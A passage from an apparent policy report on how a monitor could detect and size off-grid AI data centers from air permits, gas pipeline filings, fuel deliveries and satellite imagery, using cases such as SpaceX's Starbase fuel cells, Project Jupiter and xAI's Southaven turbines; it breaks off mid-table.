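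An AI monitor would have some advantages over Siemens. It could ask to see the machines at the declared site, ask again a year later, and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's list. If 40 engines were missing from the site, that would justify a search even if the monitor didn't know where they had gone. These checks would work only for machines that someone had reported, and they would have to include sites declared as factories or oilfields.

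## Reading air permits and other public filings

A monitor can learn about generators from an air permit even if neither the manufacturer nor the buyer reports them. In the United States, a company that wants to build a gas-fueled power plant generally needs a permit from the state's environmental agency before construction starts. The agency has to estimate how much the plant will pollute, so it usually asks for the model, number, capacity, fuel and location of the generators. The permit therefore identifies the site, which is the information most likely to be missing from a manufacturer's order book. The permit application for Stargate Frontier listed the engine models and numbers, which five announcements had left out.

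### One filing at Starbase

On November 13, 2026, SpaceX applied to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality for a permit to run about 4.3 GW of Bloom fuel cells at Starbase, its rocket launch site. Hindustan Times' *Musk's SpaceX to use Bloom Energy Systems*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes the filing as the first clear evidence of a relationship between the two companies. According to the filing, the data center is for training an AI model for Starmind, a planned network of data centers in orbit.

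SpaceX's air permit filing for its Texas AI data center came early, because most new projects in the state that release air pollutants need a permit before construction can start, according to CNA's *SpaceX to use Bloom fuel cells for Texas AI data center*. But Bloomberg had to make a public records request to get the filing, and its report appeared 17 days after SpaceX applied.

IT之家's *SpaceX 得州 Starmind 数据中心靠燃料电池供电，排污认定卡监管红线*, a Chinese news article, reports more than 13,000 units. That is consistent with Bloom's 325 kW cabinet, since 4.3 GW would require about 13,200 of them.

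Estimating the computing capacity is harder. With the worked example's overhead and reserve, 4.3 GW would support about 3 GW of computing, enough for 2.3 million H100s. However, Project Jupiter expects to use only 1,600 MW of its 2,462 MW of Bloom cells. If Starbase has the same ratio, its site load would be about 2.8 GW, enough for 1.8 million H100s. SpaceX plans to use chips of its own design, so these counts only indicate the scale.

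The filing doesn't show whether Bloom has accepted an order or when it would deliver. A Bloom executive quoted by IT之家 expects the company to be able to make 4 to 5 GW a year by the end of 2027, so Starbase alone would take about a year's output at that rate. The application treats the whole installation as a single emission point, labeled BL-01 in the passage quoted by Freedom Bunker. That is enough to calculate pollution, but a monitor would need a site plan to count cabinets.

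### Permit tiers and the 250-ton line

How closely a regulator examines a plant depends mainly on its potential to emit, which is the most tons of a pollutant its permit would let it release in a year. The table gives the usual tiers under the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law. States do most of the permitting, and the lower tiers vary considerably from state to state.

| Tier | When it usually applies | What a monitor can expect to find |
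|---|---|---|
| Major-source review | 250 short tons a year or more of one main pollutant | A long application, air-quality modeling and a public comment period |
| Minor-source permit | Below that line | An equipment list and emissions calculation, with less review |
| Standard permit or permit by rule | The plant meets conditions the state has set in advance | A short registration, often with little or no public comment |
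| Exemption | The state considers the equipment too small, temporary or mobile | Perhaps a letter, perhaps nothing |

The 250-ton threshold applies to engines and simple turbines in areas that meet federal air standards. It drops to 100 tons for large power plants that use steam, which include most combined-cycle plants. In areas that don't meet the standards, the threshold can be lower still. Plants that could emit 100 tons also need a separate operating permit, but a new plant can have up to a year after it starts operating to apply, so this permit may come too late to give warning.

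Calculating potential to emit takes one multiplication and a change of units:

> short tons per year = capacity in kW × hours per year × grams per kWh ÷ 907,185

A 250 MW gas plant with good exhaust treatment might emit 0.10 g of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. Running all year, or 8,760 hours, it would generate 2.19 billion kWh and emit about 241 short tons, just under the threshold. At the same rate, the 187 MW plant for 100,000 H100s would emit 181 tons, and the 29 MW plant for an equivalent cluster of newer chips would emit 28 tons. The smallest clusters are therefore likely to fall into the tiers that produce the least paperwork.

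A developer can also accept a legal limit on fuel or running hours to keep a plant's potential to emit below the permitting threshold. A monitor should look for that limit, because it can indicate a cluster's size better than the equipment list can. For example, a plant with 400 MW of generators that may produce no more than 2.19 billion kWh a year can average only 250 MW. The other 150 MW is reserve or capacity for short peaks.

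### Why fuel cells get lighter review

Fuel cells emit so little nitrogen oxide that a site can install far more capacity before reaching the emissions threshold. SpaceX expects its 4.3 GW of fuel cells to emit 57 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to IT之家. That is about 0.0014 g per kWh if the cells run at full capacity, roughly a seventieth of the rate in the example above.

Carbon monoxide, at 245 tons, is the pollutant closest to the 250-ton threshold at Starbase. At the same emission rate, SpaceX could add less than 90 MW before crossing that threshold. The next table compares how much capacity could stay under 250 tons at three emission rates. The first rate comes from a lawsuit over xAI's trailer-mounted turbines in Mississippi.

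| Equipment | Pollutant that reaches the line first | Capacity that fits under 250 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer-mounted turbines, at the rate alleged in Mississippi | Nitrogen oxides | 73 MW |
| Gas plant at 0.10 g/kWh | Nitrogen oxides | 259 MW |
| Fuel cells, at SpaceX's rate | Carbon monoxide | About 4,390 MW |

SpaceX may still face major-source review, because it has also applied to install gas turbines at Starbase. TechRadar's *SpaceX plans massive $24 billion gas-powered Texas data center* (2026) reports an application for 35 turbines totaling 748 MW. Eight are to stay and power a second AI data center, equipped with conventional chips, next to the first. IT之家 gives emissions for both plants, and their combined total exceeds 250 tons per year for each of the three pollutants.

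| Pollutant | Fuel cells | Eight turbines | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 57 | 244 | 301 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 188 | 89 | 277 |
| Carbon monoxide | 245 | 156 | 401 |

Federal rules allow a regulator to treat facilities as one source if they have the same owner, belong to the same industry and are on adjoining land. SpaceX argues that its two plants are economically independent and should count separately, and Texas has to decide. A monitor can add up the permits for neighboring plants without waiting for that decision, though it should avoid counting the same computing twice. The other 27 turbines are presumably temporary, so adding 748 MW to 4.3 GW would probably overstate the final size of the campus.

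Since a 2014 Supreme Court decision, greenhouse gases alone can't make a plant a major source. Project Jupiter's fuel cells would emit more greenhouse gases than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). A fuel-cell plant of that size could still fall below the 250-ton threshold.

### Project Jupiter's permit

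Project Jupiter's switch from gas turbines to fuel cells should have made its permit easier to get. A 2,462 MW gas plant that emits 0.10 g of nitrogen oxides per kWh would release almost 2,400 tons of them a year. At the emission rates SpaceX gives for Starbase, fuel cells of the same capacity would release about 33 tons, along with 140 tons of carbon monoxide.

New Mexico was due to decide on the permit by November 23, 2026, and appears not to have done so. The state's Supreme Court paused the proceedings in August while it considered challenges from environmental groups, then allowed the proceedings to resume in September (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*). The hearing officer withdrew in the meantime. In October, Oracle announced a redesign that it said would cut emissions by about 35%, and the state complained that such late changes meant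 the application was not ready.

On November 3 the state and the developers jointly asked to cancel a hearing set for December 7. The agency said it couldn't estimate how long its review would take, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). Two weeks later Oracle said the permit was still under review. The site already has buildings, but they have no power. The permit decision will probably fall to the administration of Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who has promised to pause large data center projects on her first day in office.

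So fuel cells make a lighter review possible but don't guarantee a quick one. The dispute has been useful to monitors because opponents read the application and found that Bloom based its emissions estimate on a test of one 65 kW module, multiplied by 37,800. They object that any error in the test is multiplied by the same number. The multiplier also confirms the size of the plant, because 37,800 modules of 65 kW come to 2,457 MW. The dispute also revealed that Oracle means to install 2,462 MW but use only 1,600 MW.

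The emissions figures are less reliable than the equipment list. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that state staff noticed some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling. Someone using such data to estimate megawatts from tons of pollution could be off by a factor of two.

### The turbines at Southaven

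Permit records won't show a plant that the state has exempted from needing a permit. In August 2025, xAI, which SpaceX now owns and has renamed SpaceXAI, began running gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its Colossus 2 data center across the state line in Memphis. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality required no air permit. It had written in July that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary", since each would stay on a flatbed trailer.

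The plant then grew from 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 to 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) puts the number at 69 by October. The exemption lasts up to 12 months, but the state has let some turbines run five months longer because their permanent replacements are late.

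A monitor reading air permits would have first had good evidence in March 2026, when Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for the site. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) reports that the permanent plant will have a capacity of 1.2 GW and that the company will remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. The permit came about seven months after the first turbines started, but the permanent plant's capacity was a fair guide to the eventual capacity of the temporary fleet. The first 27 turbines averaged about 18 MW, and 69 of that size would total nearly 1.3 GW.

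Most of the detail about the temporary turbines comes from a lawsuit. The NAACP warned xAI in February 2026 that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act and filed the suit on April 14, according to the complaint published by Earthjustice (2026), one of the law groups representing it. The suit alleges that at least 27 turbines were on site by April 7, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW and the potential to emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). That is almost seven times the 250-ton threshold. The NAACP's later figure of more than 5,000 tons, reported in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, probably reflects the larger fleet.

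The main legal question is whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source of pollution, like a truck, or a stationary one, like a power plant. xAI argued that its turbines were mobile and needed no permit. The plaintiffs point out that each weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. They also argue that a state can't waive a federal requirement, because state rules must be at least as strict as federal ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in January 2026 that such turbines weren't exempt as mobile sources, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

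In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, citing the military's use of xAI's models. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also refused xAI's own request, finding that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She hasn't yet decided whether xAI is liable or whether to order the turbines shut down while the case continues. Setty (2026) reported on November 30, in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, that the government was asking Brown for permission to appeal.

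For now, the exemption stands in practice. Mississippi's regulator says the ruling doesn't bind it, because it isn't a party to the case, and that it will adjust its policies once the litigation ends. If higher courts agree with Judge Brown, developers would struggle to bring in large trailer-mounted turbines without a permit, and a monitor would gain a permit record it now lacks. If they disagree, other states could copy Mississippi's exemption.

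xAI's first Memphis site had gone through a similar sequence. It ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP said had no permits, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15. Someone who counted only the permitted machines would have missed more than half of the plant at its peak.

### Late filings and other records

Developers sometimes start work before they have a permit. SpaceXAI started building at Southaven without the construction permits meant to keep polluted rainwater out of streams. State officials realized at a meeting in July 2026 that work had already begun on about 30 acres, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. Inspectors visited the next day and judged that construction on one property had begun around the start of the year, so the regulator had been unaware of it for about six months.

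SpaceXAI then told investors that it might have to pay as much as $6.1 million in fines. At the revenue Pandey and colleagues estimate, one megawatt of AI computing would earn that much in about seven months, so a penalty of this size gives a developer little reason to wait. A monitor should read securities filings as well as permits. In this case, the public learned of the possible fines from the company's report to investors before the state released its records.

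All these records can be harder to find when the applicant has an unfamiliar name. MZX Tech, a SpaceXAI subsidiary, applied for permits at Southaven, and Yucca Growth Infrastructure is the applicant for Project Jupiter's power plant. A search for "xAI" or "Oracle" could miss both. Searching by equipment model, capacity and location would work better, and company registration records can then help identify the owner.

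Ohio approves some on-site gas plants through a fast track, which gives outsiders less time to find and question a filing. The record still exists, so a monitor mainly loses warning time. In Texas, the problem in 2026 was access to filings. Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in environmental permits for data centers in September, but campaigners noticed that the state was still clearing some construction permits. The permitting agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated electronic filing system, so companies had to apply on paper, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal reviews in November. In the meantime, a monitor that collected Texas filings automatically would have needed another way to get them.

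### Do federal surveys count off-grid plants?

The best national list of US generators comes from Form EIA-860, an annual survey by the Energy Information Administration. It records each generator's location, technology, capacity and starting date. Plants with at least 1 MW of total capacity must report both existing and planned generators, so the survey covers even the seven-engine plant for a cluster of newer chips.

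But the form's instructions limit reporting to plants that are connected to the grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. A behind-the-meter plant at a grid-connected data center has to report even if it never sells electricity, but a plant with no grid connection doesn't. Meta's El Paso plant could therefore stay outside the survey for its first five years, until the utility connects the site. Monarch and Joule, which are planned without any connection, might never appear in it.

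Grid operators' records have the same gap. For the audit that Abbott ordered, the Texas grid operator surveyed data center projects seeking a connection, and 93% of the 465 replied. Their answers would help a monitor with almost every large grid-connected site in the state, but a developer who never asks to connect wouldn't be on the list.

The simplest fix would be for EIA-860 to cover plants above some capacity whether or not they are connected to the grid. A monitor could then compare the survey with permits and manufacturers' orders. If a 200 MW plant appeared in only two of the three, the monitor could at least ask why it was missing from the third. The survey would still depend on owners reporting honestly, and it collects more information about who runs a generator than about who uses the computers.

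### Permits with no project behind them

Permits can also cause false alarms. In Texas, someone obtained a permit for 560 MW of fuel cells for a $900 fee, but there was no project. At the usual prices, the fuel cells would cost $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion. A monitor that assumed the project was real would start looking for about 1,700 cabinets and a cluster of about 300,000 H100s.

Speculators have good reason to apply for air permits, because a permitted site is worth more to a developer in a hurry and an application costs very little compared with the possible gain. Lighter review filters out fewer weak projects because the state asks for less evidence. Fuel cells qualify for lighter review at much larger capacities than engines or turbines do, so a fuel-cell permit for hundreds of megawatts is weaker evidence of a real plant than a major-source permit for turbines of the same capacity.

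Even serious projects can remain unbuilt for years. In mid-2026, far more of the capacity in Thomas's count had permits than was running. Developers may also apply for more capacity than they intend to install, as VoltaGrid may have done at Frontier.

A monitor can treat a permit as a reason to look for evidence of a firmer commitment, such as a deposit on equipment, a lease with a tenant or construction on the site. Under federal rules, a major-source permit normally expires if construction doesn't start within 18 months, unless the developer gets an extension. If that deadline passes with no equipment order or construction, the monitor can give the site a low priority but should keep the record, because another developer may buy the site later.

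### What depends on open government

All of this depends on agencies publishing the filings they receive or releasing them on request, which can't be taken for granted even in the United States. Many public officials signed nondisclosure agreements related to Project Jupiter, according to a report by the New Mexico Environmental Law Center, which is suing the county over its approval of the project. The center published the report in September 2026 and withdrew it less than a day later, after a lawyer for the developers sent a cease-and-desist letter. It has since put the report back online and stands by it, but the lawyer maintains that it contains false statements (KRWG, *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats*, 2026).

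The European Union has comparable records. Its Industrial Emissions Directive requires a permit for combustion plants that can take in 50 MW or more of fuel energy, which for gas engines means roughly 20 MW of electricity. Governments have to make these permits public. A separate directive requires national registers of smaller combustion plants, down to 1 MW of fuel energy. The 29 MW plant would need a full permit, and even a single 4.25 MW engine would have to be registered. Both laws cover burning fuel, so they may not apply to fuel cells.

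The EU also requires data centers themselves to report their energy use and other figures to a European database if they have at least 500 kW of computing equipment. This covers sites far smaller than any cluster discussed here, with or without a grid connection, but sites used only for defense or civil protection are exempt. The public sees mainly totals for groups of data centers, so inspectors with access to the individual entries could learn much more than an outside researcher can.

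The Gulf states require environmental approval for power plants too, but they don't appear to have public permit files that regularly list generators by model and number. Documents sometimes become public when an international lender requires an environmental assessment before financing a project, but a state-backed data center paid for from a sovereign wealth fund may never need such a lender. Most of the equipment in these countries is imported, so a monitor would probably learn more from its exporters.

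China makes more information public than one might expect. Its environment ministry runs a national website for pollution permits, and these permits can describe a plant's main equipment, fuel and emission limits. Developers also generally have to publish environmental assessments of large projects. The law exempts projects that the state considers secret. An outside monitor could use these records to study China's commercial data centers, but it couldn't treat a missing permit as evidence that a cluster doesn't exist. Getting such evidence would require an agreement that gives inspectors access to the secret files or the sites.

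## Following the fuel

A gas plant without a public permit still has to burn gas, and that fuel provides different evidence from equipment purchases. A developer buys machines once, from any of many sellers, and can take delivery far from the site, but gas has to reach the site whenever the generators run, for years. The supplier usually knows where the gas is going and measures it carefully, because the bill depends on the volume.

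### From gas to megawatts

A generator's heat rate is the fuel energy it burns to produce one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Americans measure it in British thermal units (Btu). A perfect generator would need 3,412 Btu per kWh, and real ones need roughly two to three times that. A cubic foot of pipeline gas holds about 1,037 Btu, which gives the daily gas volume:

> million cubic feet per day = output in MW × 24 × heat rate in Btu per kWh ÷ 1,037,000

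Many contracts use dekatherms instead. A dekatherm is 1 million Btu, or slightly less than 1,000 cubic feet.

The formula can be checked against Nexus Hubbard, a campus planned in central Texas. The pipeline company Energy Transfer has agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which Holbrook and colleagues estimate is enough for about 750 MW of the gas engines ordered for the site. That implies a heat rate of roughly 8,600 Btu per kWh, within 4% of the roughly 8,300 that the US Energy Information Administration has assumed for new engine plants. This checks only the arithmetic, though, because Holbrook and colleagues may have calculated the 750 MW from the contract.

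Fuel use for the cluster of 100,000 H100s depends on the 156 MW site load rather than the 187 MW installed, because idle spare machines burn nothing. At 8,600 Btu per kWh, the site needs about 31 million cubic feet of gas a day, around half as much as a large ammonia factory uses.

The next table uses the Energy Information Administration's planning assumptions for three kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | Heat rate (Btu per kWh) | Gas for a 156 MW site (million cubic feet a day) | Output from 150 million cubic feet a day |
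|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | 6,500 | 23 | 1,000 MW |
| Gas engines | 8,300 | 30 | 780 MW |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 9,100 | 33 | 710 MW |

Trailer-mounted turbines tend to burn more fuel than this, all turbines become less efficient at part load, and fuel cells lose efficiency as they age. Manufacturers also often quote heat rates on a basis that leaves out some of the fuel's energy, which makes them about 10% lower than they would be on the basis used in American gas contracts. A monitor who mixed the two would overestimate a plant's output by about 10%.

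A monitor who knows the gas flow but not the equipment can be wrong about the electricity generated by up to 40%. If the monitor also knows the equipment, a gas meter could give the electricity generated to within several percent. This is much more accurate than counting generators, which requires guessing how many are spares. Working out the number of chips is still difficult because it depends on the cooling load and the type of chip.

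Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing, so they also need less gas. A cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s but a site load of only 24 MW would use a little under 5 million cubic feet of gas a day.

The table below compares the ways to deliver fuel. The practical sizes are rough judgments, based partly on the calculations that follow.

| Route | Who holds the records | What is visible on the ground | Practical size |
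|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pipeline | Pipeline company or gas utility | A meter station | Up to the local spare capacity |
| New branch line | Pipeline company and its regulator | A cleared strip during construction, then meter stations | Hundreds of megawatts or more; slow for a small plant far from a pipeline |
| Trucked gas | Gas supplier and trucking company | Trailers, unloading equipment and constant traffic | Tens of megawatts, or more for some months |
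| Diesel | Fuel distributor | Tanks and tanker trucks | Days or weeks for a large site |
| Gas at the wellhead | Well operator and state oil and gas agency | Generators beside wells | A few megawatts, or tens with several wells |

### Gas from an existing pipeline

A site beside a pipeline with spare capacity may need only a short connection and a meter. This supply route leaves the least visible evidence, and a plant burning 5 million cubic feet of gas a day would look much like a large factory.

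The company supplying gas to an AI cluster's generators would have a contract and daily readings. Interstate pipelines in the United States must publish lists of their firm customers and the amount of gas scheduled each day at their delivery points. Traders already use these figures to estimate how much gas power plants are burning, and a monitor could do the same for AI clusters. Local gas utilities and pipelines that stay within one state generally publish much less, so a monitor would need the legal power to request this information from them.

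Gas utilities also hear from developers early. S&P Global reports that AltaGas, which owns several utilities, considers medium-sized data centers a "sweet spot" and expects each to need $10 million to $40 million of new infrastructure. Another utility, One Gas, steers developers toward places where its network has more capacity. A developer who never applied for a grid connection may therefore have made a similar request to the gas company.

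A nearby pipeline is weak evidence by itself. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the important measure is how much firm gas can reach the plant's meter at a pressure its machines can use. Without a firm contract, the supplier can cut deliveries when the pipeline is full. Former power plant sites are attractive partly because they may already have a suitable connection. xAI's Southaven plant is on one such site, which an affiliate bought in July 2025, a month before the first turbines started running.

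### What the Green Chile pipeline disclosed

A plant needs a new branch line if nearby pipes cannot deliver enough gas. If the branch is part of the interstate network, its builder normally needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which publishes the application.

On January 29, 2026, for example, Transwestern, a pipeline company owned by Energy Transfer, applied to build the Green Chile pipeline for Project Jupiter. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes 17.77 miles of 24-inch pipe, costing about $60.2 million and able to deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day. According to the notice, the customer is Green Chile Ventures and the gas will generate electricity for an AI data center. A company with a different name, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, applied for the air permit, so a monitor would have had to match the two filings by location.

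Oracle then identified itself as an interested party. When the pipeline had problems, Oracle joined Transwestern in asking the commission for more time to submit a missing document, according to KANW's *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (2026).

Opponents' statements also gave monitors an unusually clear link between the gas supply and its user. The consumer group Public Citizen filed a protest saying that the line's sole use was to supply nearly 3,000 MW of generation for Project Jupiter, and that New Mexico had refused it a route across about a mile of state land. In October, the state's attorney general wrote that the line had "no reason to exist" except to fuel the campus, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026).

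However, a public filing can go unread. The application ran to nearly 900 pages, and KANW's *Texas energy company seeks federal approval for pipeline through New Mexico* (2026) found that several state officials hadn't known about the line until reporters called them. Transwestern had also chosen a fast-track procedure that would have approved the line automatically if nobody had protested by April 13.

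Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission protested because the application lacked a finding from the state's historic preservation office. Transwestern missed the deadline for supplying it, so the pipeline had to go through a full review. The commission's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) set December 3 as the deadline for the remaining federal decisions. The federal Bureau of Land Management had approved 16 miles of the route after a 14-day review, but New Mexico's land commissioner refused the section on state land again in July (D'Ammassa, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, 2026).

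A monitor can also use these disputes to estimate when the cluster could start. The contract called for gas by August 15, 2026, but the day before that deadline, Transwestern moved the date to February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues think even this is optimistic. They expect the first gas in April or May, and enough for the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. They found no comparable line that had won approval as quickly as the February date would require.

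The pipeline's capacity is harder to interpret than its purpose. When Transwestern applied, Project Jupiter was going to use gas turbines. At 9,100 Btu per kWh, the pipeline's 400,000 dekatherms a day could fuel about 1,830 MW of turbines, well short of the nearly 3,000 MW planned. Three months later the developers switched to fuel cells, and the commission's July notice gave the same pipeline capacity. That much gas could fuel about 2,560 MW of fuel cells at 6,500 Btu per kWh, slightly more than the 2,462 MW Oracle means to install. If Oracle uses only 1,600 MW, as it plans, the campus will need about 250,000 dekatherms a day, and more than a third of the pipeline's capacity will go unused.

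A monitor should also check for neighboring lines. KANW (2026) reported in August that Energy Transfer planned a second branch, called Red Chile, 50 feet from the first.

The pipe will be underground, but its route will still be visible. The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* describes a permanent right-of-way 50 feet wide. Over the pipeline's full length, that strip covers about 108 acres, mostly desert, with a meter station at each end.

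### A pipeline built within Texas

A new pipeline in Texas can leave a much thinner record. If it stays within the state, Holbrook and colleagues write, its builder answers mainly to the Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. The builder still needs easements from landowners and federal permits to cross certain waters. But usually no federal agency reviews the whole project and lets opponents question it, as one did in the Green Chile case.

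Texas requires operators to register their pipelines and publishes maps of them, so a monitor could look for a new line ending at a data center. This is easier when developers build their own lines, as some do. Crusoe filed under its own name for a 16-inch line to its Abilene power plant. Another developer, Trailblazer Infrastructure, disclosed a 31-mile, $120 million extension in a local tax financing plan, so a monitor reading only pipeline records would have missed it.

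Nexus Hubbard became public through its gas supplier. According to S&P Global, Energy Transfer's co-chief executive said on May 5, 2026 that the company would supply Nexus Hubbard from its Texas pipeline system from the end of the year. Energy Transfer had a commercial reason to mention the deal, but a supplier that sold gas through pipes it already owned and kept quiet might have left no public evidence.

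Monitors can also get less warning of pipelines built within Texas. Energy Transfer's Franklin Farms branch in Louisiana needs federal approval, and its timetable allows 19 months from filing to first gas. A pipeline within Texas needs no such public review before construction, though one landowner's refusal can force a private developer to change the route.

### Gas by truck

A developer who can't wait for a pipeline can truck in compressed or liquefied gas. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Oracle has done this for more than a year at a data center outside Salt Lake City, at about four times the price of pipeline gas. It adds that Oracle may do the same at Project Jupiter.

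The price is less of an obstacle for an AI cluster because the computing would earn far more than the extra fuel would cost. If pipeline gas costs $3 per million Btu, paying four times as much would add about $100 million a year to the 156 MW site's fuel bill. At the rate Pandey and colleagues estimate, the computing there would earn $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year.

The traffic is a bigger problem. A large modern trailer carries around 400,000 cubic feet of compressed gas. A tanker of liquefied gas carries the equivalent of about 800,000 cubic feet, because cooling gas into a liquid shrinks it far more than compressing it does.

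| Site | Gas needed (million cubic feet a day) | Compressed-gas loads a day | Liquefied-gas loads a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 MW, newer chips | 4.8 | 12 | 6 |
| 156 MW, 100,000 H100s | 31 | 78 | 39 |
| Project Jupiter, using 1,600 MW of fuel cells | 241 | About 600 | About 300 |

Twelve loads a day is one every two hours, which neighbors might take for ordinary deliveries. Seventy-eight loads a day means a full trailer arrives and an empty one leaves every 18 minutes, day and night. Powering all of Project Jupiter with compressed gas would require a trailer every two and a half minutes, so trucks could realistically power only the first part of the campus.

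Trucking also creates records elsewhere. A meter records compressed gas as it leaves the pipeline at a compressor station, and the supplier needs a delivery address. Thirty-nine tankers of liquefied gas a day would hold about 390,000 gallons, more than many small liquefaction plants produce. For a large site, a monitor might therefore do better to ask the few suppliers able to provide that much gas than to look for the trucks.

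### Diesel

Diesel is easier to obtain than compressed gas, but it doesn't suit continuous use. The 156 MW site would burn about 260,000 gallons a day, or 35 tanker loads, which would cost more than $330 million a year at $3.50 a gallon. The exhaust would also be dirtier than a gas engine's, and permits for emergency diesel generators normally limit their running hours.

Fuel distributors have sales records, and tax authorities may too. Storage tanks are weak evidence, because conventional data centers also keep diesel for their emergency generators. Repeated deliveries are better evidence, because a 24 MW site running on diesel would need five or six tankers a day, while a site that only tests its generators for a few hours a month doesn't need daily deliveries.

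### Gas from the well, and the bitcoin precedent

Oil wells often produce gas that operators burn off in a flare because they have no pipeline to sell it into. A generator can use that gas instead. State agencies usually collect monthly reports of how much gas each operator sold, flared or used on site, but an entry for gas "used on site" may not show that the gas powered computers.

The gas supply limits the size of the cluster. A new shale oil well might produce 1 or 2 million cubic feet of gas a day, and that output might fall by more than half in the first year. The 24 MW site would need several such wells and new ones regularly, and the 156 MW site would need dozens. A larger site would more likely connect to the network of pipes that collects gas from many wells, and the network's operator would have meter readings. Changes in the composition of raw gas can also force a generator to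 run at reduced output, as Holbrook and colleagues note.

Bitcoin miners have used wellhead gas for years, which partially tests whether anyone notices small computing sites that make their own power. When Crusoe, which started out in this business, sold its mining operation to the bitcoin company NYDIG in 2025, it had more than 400 container-sized data centers and over 250 MW of generation, or roughly 0.6 MW per container. Crusoe promoted these sites as a way to reduce flaring, so they weren't secret.

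A bitcoin company, Link Global, ran about 5 MW of gas generators at a well site in Sturgeon County, Alberta, Canada, without the required approval from the province's utilities commission. That much power could run about 3,000 H100s. The commission investigated after neighbors complained about the noise.

A small site can operate for a while without the regulator knowing, and neighbors may notice it before anyone finds it in the records. We can't tell from a few known cases how many sites went unnoticed. Bitcoin mining is also easier to spread across small sites than AI training, because each container of mining machines works almost independently and needs only a modest internet connection. An AI developer would have to connect thousands of chips at one site with fast cables or accept the difficulties of training across several sites.

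### When the gas doesn't match the cluster

A plant's gas contract can support much less power than its air permit would allow. Nexus Hubbard's pending permit covers 5,230 MW, seven times what its contracted gas could run. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that either more gas contracts will follow or the developer sought a large permit as a hedge. The contract also allows the gas volume to increase. Until it does, a monitor can treat 750 MW as the most those engines could supply continuously from the contracted gas.

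A gas contract can also be for more fuel than a site's generators need. Energy Transfer agreed in February 2025 to supply up to 450,000 million Btu a day to a campus that CloudBurst is planning near San Marcos, Texas. The American Public Power Association reports that this would support up to about 1.2 GW of generation. That works out to 15,600 Btu per kWh, nearly twice what gas engines need. CloudBurst may want room for peaks or expansion, but a monitor who assumed typical engines would infer almost 2.3 GW. The deal also depended on CloudBurst making a final investment decision with its customer, so the cluster might not be built.

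Even an accurate gas meter may not show how much power a data center uses. In Freestone County, Texas, regulators have approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center. The plant can also serve the grid, so its gas use doesn't reveal the data center's share of the power. If an existing plant diverts electricity from the grid to a new cluster, its gas consumption may hardly change.

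A chemical plant or refinery next to a data center causes a similar problem if both take gas through one meter. The 31 million cubic feet a day needed to power 100,000 H100s could look like an expansion of the plant. Steady use through day and night wouldn't reveal the data center, since many plants also run continuously. A monitor would need separate readings for the generators, or at least figures for the plant's output, to estimate how much gas the plant used and how much was left for electricity.

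Franklin Farms could mislead a monitor in the opposite direction. Its main pipe is to carry a billion cubic feet of gas a day to new power plants owned by the utility Entergy, which will supply Meta's Hyperion campus through the grid. The gas is partly for AI, but a monitor who counted the pipe as supply for an off-grid cluster would wrongly expect Meta to own the generators.

A site running entirely on solar panels and batteries would have no gas contract, pipeline or fuel deliveries, so a monitor would have to find it through its equipment, its land or its chips.

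## Finding and counting units from above

Most power equipment stands outdoors, where a satellite or an aircraft can photograph it. The 430 MW of panels in the solar and battery example would cover roughly 10 square kilometers. They would be easy to spot but would look like any other solar farm. Engines, turbines and fuel cells take up far less ground.

A monitor might use images to check what stands at a known address or to find an unreported site. Nearly all published successes are checks at known addresses.

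### What the machines look like

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes which parts of a data center a trained analyst can recognize. It recommends images in which each pixel covers 50 cm or less. At 50 cm, a 100-foot turbine trailer is about 60 pixels long, while a Tesla battery container is about 18 pixels long and only three or four wide.

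The table combines the study's description of turbines with the general design of the other machines.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
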